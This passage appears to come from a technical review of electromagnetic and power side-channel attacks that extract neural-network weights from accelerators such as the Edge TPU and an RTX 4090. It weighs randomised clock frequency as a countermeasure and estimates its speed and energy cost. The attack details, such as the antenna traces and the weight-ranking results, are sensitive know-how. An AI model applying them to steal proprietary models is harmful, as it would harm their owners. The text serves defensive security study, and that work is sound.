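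The setting may also be realistic. Both M1 computers with fans held 3.2 GHz under a continuous load, and a busy, well-cooled accelerator may likewise stay at its top speed. Horvath and colleagues removed the Jetson boards' heat sinks to reach the chips, then cooled the chips with an external fan. An attacker who doesn't cool the chip enough might cause it to throttle, which would make the traces harder to align.

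TPUXtract probably depends more on a steady clock, because its template matching does not correct for stretching of the trace. A typical layer on the Edge TPU covers 6,000 to 10,000 samples. If the clock ran 1% slower for the target's trace than for the template's, an 8,000-sample layer would end 80 samples, or 32 clock cycles, late. The attack takes about three hours per layer, so its high accuracy suggests that the chip's clock was steady over long periods. Kurian and colleagues did not report a test with a changing clock.

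Attacks at a fixed clock frequency show that a chip leaks information, but not how well the same attack would work against a deliberately randomised clock.

### Leakage from an RTX 4090 at two reported frequencies

*Kraken* includes one observation of a large GPU whose clock changed under load. The researchers ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card and recorded its emissions with an antenna instead of a probe next to the chip. They treated the clock as a carrier wave, like that of an AM radio station, whose strength varies with the data:

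$$s(t) = A(t)\cos(2\pi f t + \phi)$$

Here $f$ is the clock frequency, $\phi$ is a constant phase, and $A(t)$ contains the information about the weights. A radio receiver tuned to $f$ can extract $A(t)$ without recording every cycle of the clock.

The card's default boost frequency is 2,565 MHz. It stayed at that frequency when the model processed 32 inputs at once, but monitoring software showed a rise to 2,865 MHz with 128 inputs. The researchers kept the receiver at 2,565 MHz in both cases and used a t-test to compare traces with a fixed weight and traces with a random one. They found weight-related leakage both times, though the signal was slightly weaker with 128 inputs. When they tuned the receiver to the reported 2,865 MHz, the signal was negligible.

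Horvath and colleagues suggest that the clock was jumping between the two frequencies. The receiver covered only a narrow band and could not have picked up a carrier 300 MHz away, so some part of the chip must have kept emitting at around 2,565 MHz at least some of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that the software's reading was incomplete than it is that leakage survives a change of frequency. The two tests also varied weights in different parts of the model, so the clock was not the only difference between them.

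Detecting leakage is also much easier than recovering weights. In a separate experiment, the researchers assumed they knew seven of the eight weights that contributed to a result and tried to find the eighth. With 2 million traces recorded from a metre away through glass, the correct value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th out of 5,106 candidates in three parts of the model.

### The cost in speed

A designer who randomises a chip's clock must normally choose frequencies below the highest one at which the chip works reliably, so the chip slows down. If the clock spends equal time at frequencies spread evenly between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, its average speed as a share of the maximum is

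$$\frac{\bar f}{f_{\max}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to frequency ranges from the published tests on ciphers.

| Range, MHz | Average speed, share of maximum | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 38.375–39.5 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 30–65 | 73.1% | 37% |
| 25–75 | 66.7% | 50% |
| 5–100 | 52.5% | 90% |

The narrow range barely slows the chip, but CPA defeated it after simple averaging. Under this formula, the average speed is at least half the maximum for any range. The average speed is lower if the clock picks a new frequency for every cycle, because slow cycles last longer. For frequencies between 25 and 75 MHz, it is then about 61% of the maximum instead of 67%.

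Manufacturers sell accelerators largely on speed. According to Kurian and colleagues, the Edge TPU can run MobileNet V2 on almost 400 images a second. With a threefold frequency range below its present clock, its advertised 4 trillion operations a second would fall to about 2.7 trillion, and its image rate to about 267 a second. The loss would be smaller for networks that spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, if the memory kept its normal clock.

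A slower clock would not save much energy per image if the voltage stayed the same. Each inference would involve the same amount of switching, spread over a longer time. Chips also consume static power, even when no transistors switch. Sanjaya and colleagues note that static power is comparable to switching power in many modern designs. If an inference took 50% longer, its static energy use would rise by about 50%.

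A random clock makes running time unpredictable, which matters for a camera or robot that must process each image before the next arrives, but the variation largely averages out over a long computation. At two thirds of its normal speed, the Edge TPU would take about 3.75 milliseconds per image. If the frequency changed every 25 microseconds, it would be chosen at random about 150 times per image. One choice has a standard deviation of 29% of the average frequency, but the average of 150 choices has a standard deviation of only 2.4%. The drop in average speed would therefore be a bigger problem than the variation between images.

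The response to Hertzbleed gives some idea of what owners and manufacturers will accept. In the researchers' experiments, disabling frequency boost, the feature that raises the clock above its base speed, held the frequency constant and stopped the leak. They advised against it because it greatly reduces performance, and warned that on some systems the frequency might depend on the data even with boost disabled. To their knowledge, Intel and AMD had no plans to release microcode patches. Cloudflare and Microsoft adopted a software fix for SIKE that slowed decryption by 5% in one library and 11% in the other.

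A design by Avirneni and Somani, described in *Power Side Channels in Security ICs*, might recover some of the lost speed. It runs the clock faster than the circuit's normal timing limits allow and uses extra circuitry to correct the resulting errors. But the 2016 survey describes the results of random voltage and frequency scaling in general as preliminary.

The circuits that change the clock are less of an obstacle. Galli, Chiari and Zoni say they add little overhead compared with random delays, which need custom hardware or software and slow the chip considerably. The controllers in GPUs and other processors already cover a wide enough frequency range, but they would have to change frequency much faster to match the randomised clocks in the cipher tests.

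### The missing test

A search found no published test of randomised frequency scaling on a neural network accelerator. The closest match was the defence by Breier and colleagues, which adds random delays on a microcontroller but doesn't change the clock. Casalino and colleagues cite *Pareto Frequency-Aware Power Side-Channel Countermeasure Exploration on CNN Systolic Array*, which covers a relevant type of accelerator, but it is unclear from the title whether the defence changes the clock.

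The researchers who attacked accelerators did not recommend it either. For attacks from a distance, *Kraken* suggests metal shielding, which would make masking and shuffling unnecessary. For attacks close to the chip, it suggests masking or shuffling, since an attacker who holds the device could get around a shield. *BarraCUDA* also mentions added noise, and proposes starting each sum from the bias instead of zero, so that an attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together. Kurian and colleagues suggest dummy operations, changing the order of layers, running other tasks at the same time, and combining the predictions of several models.
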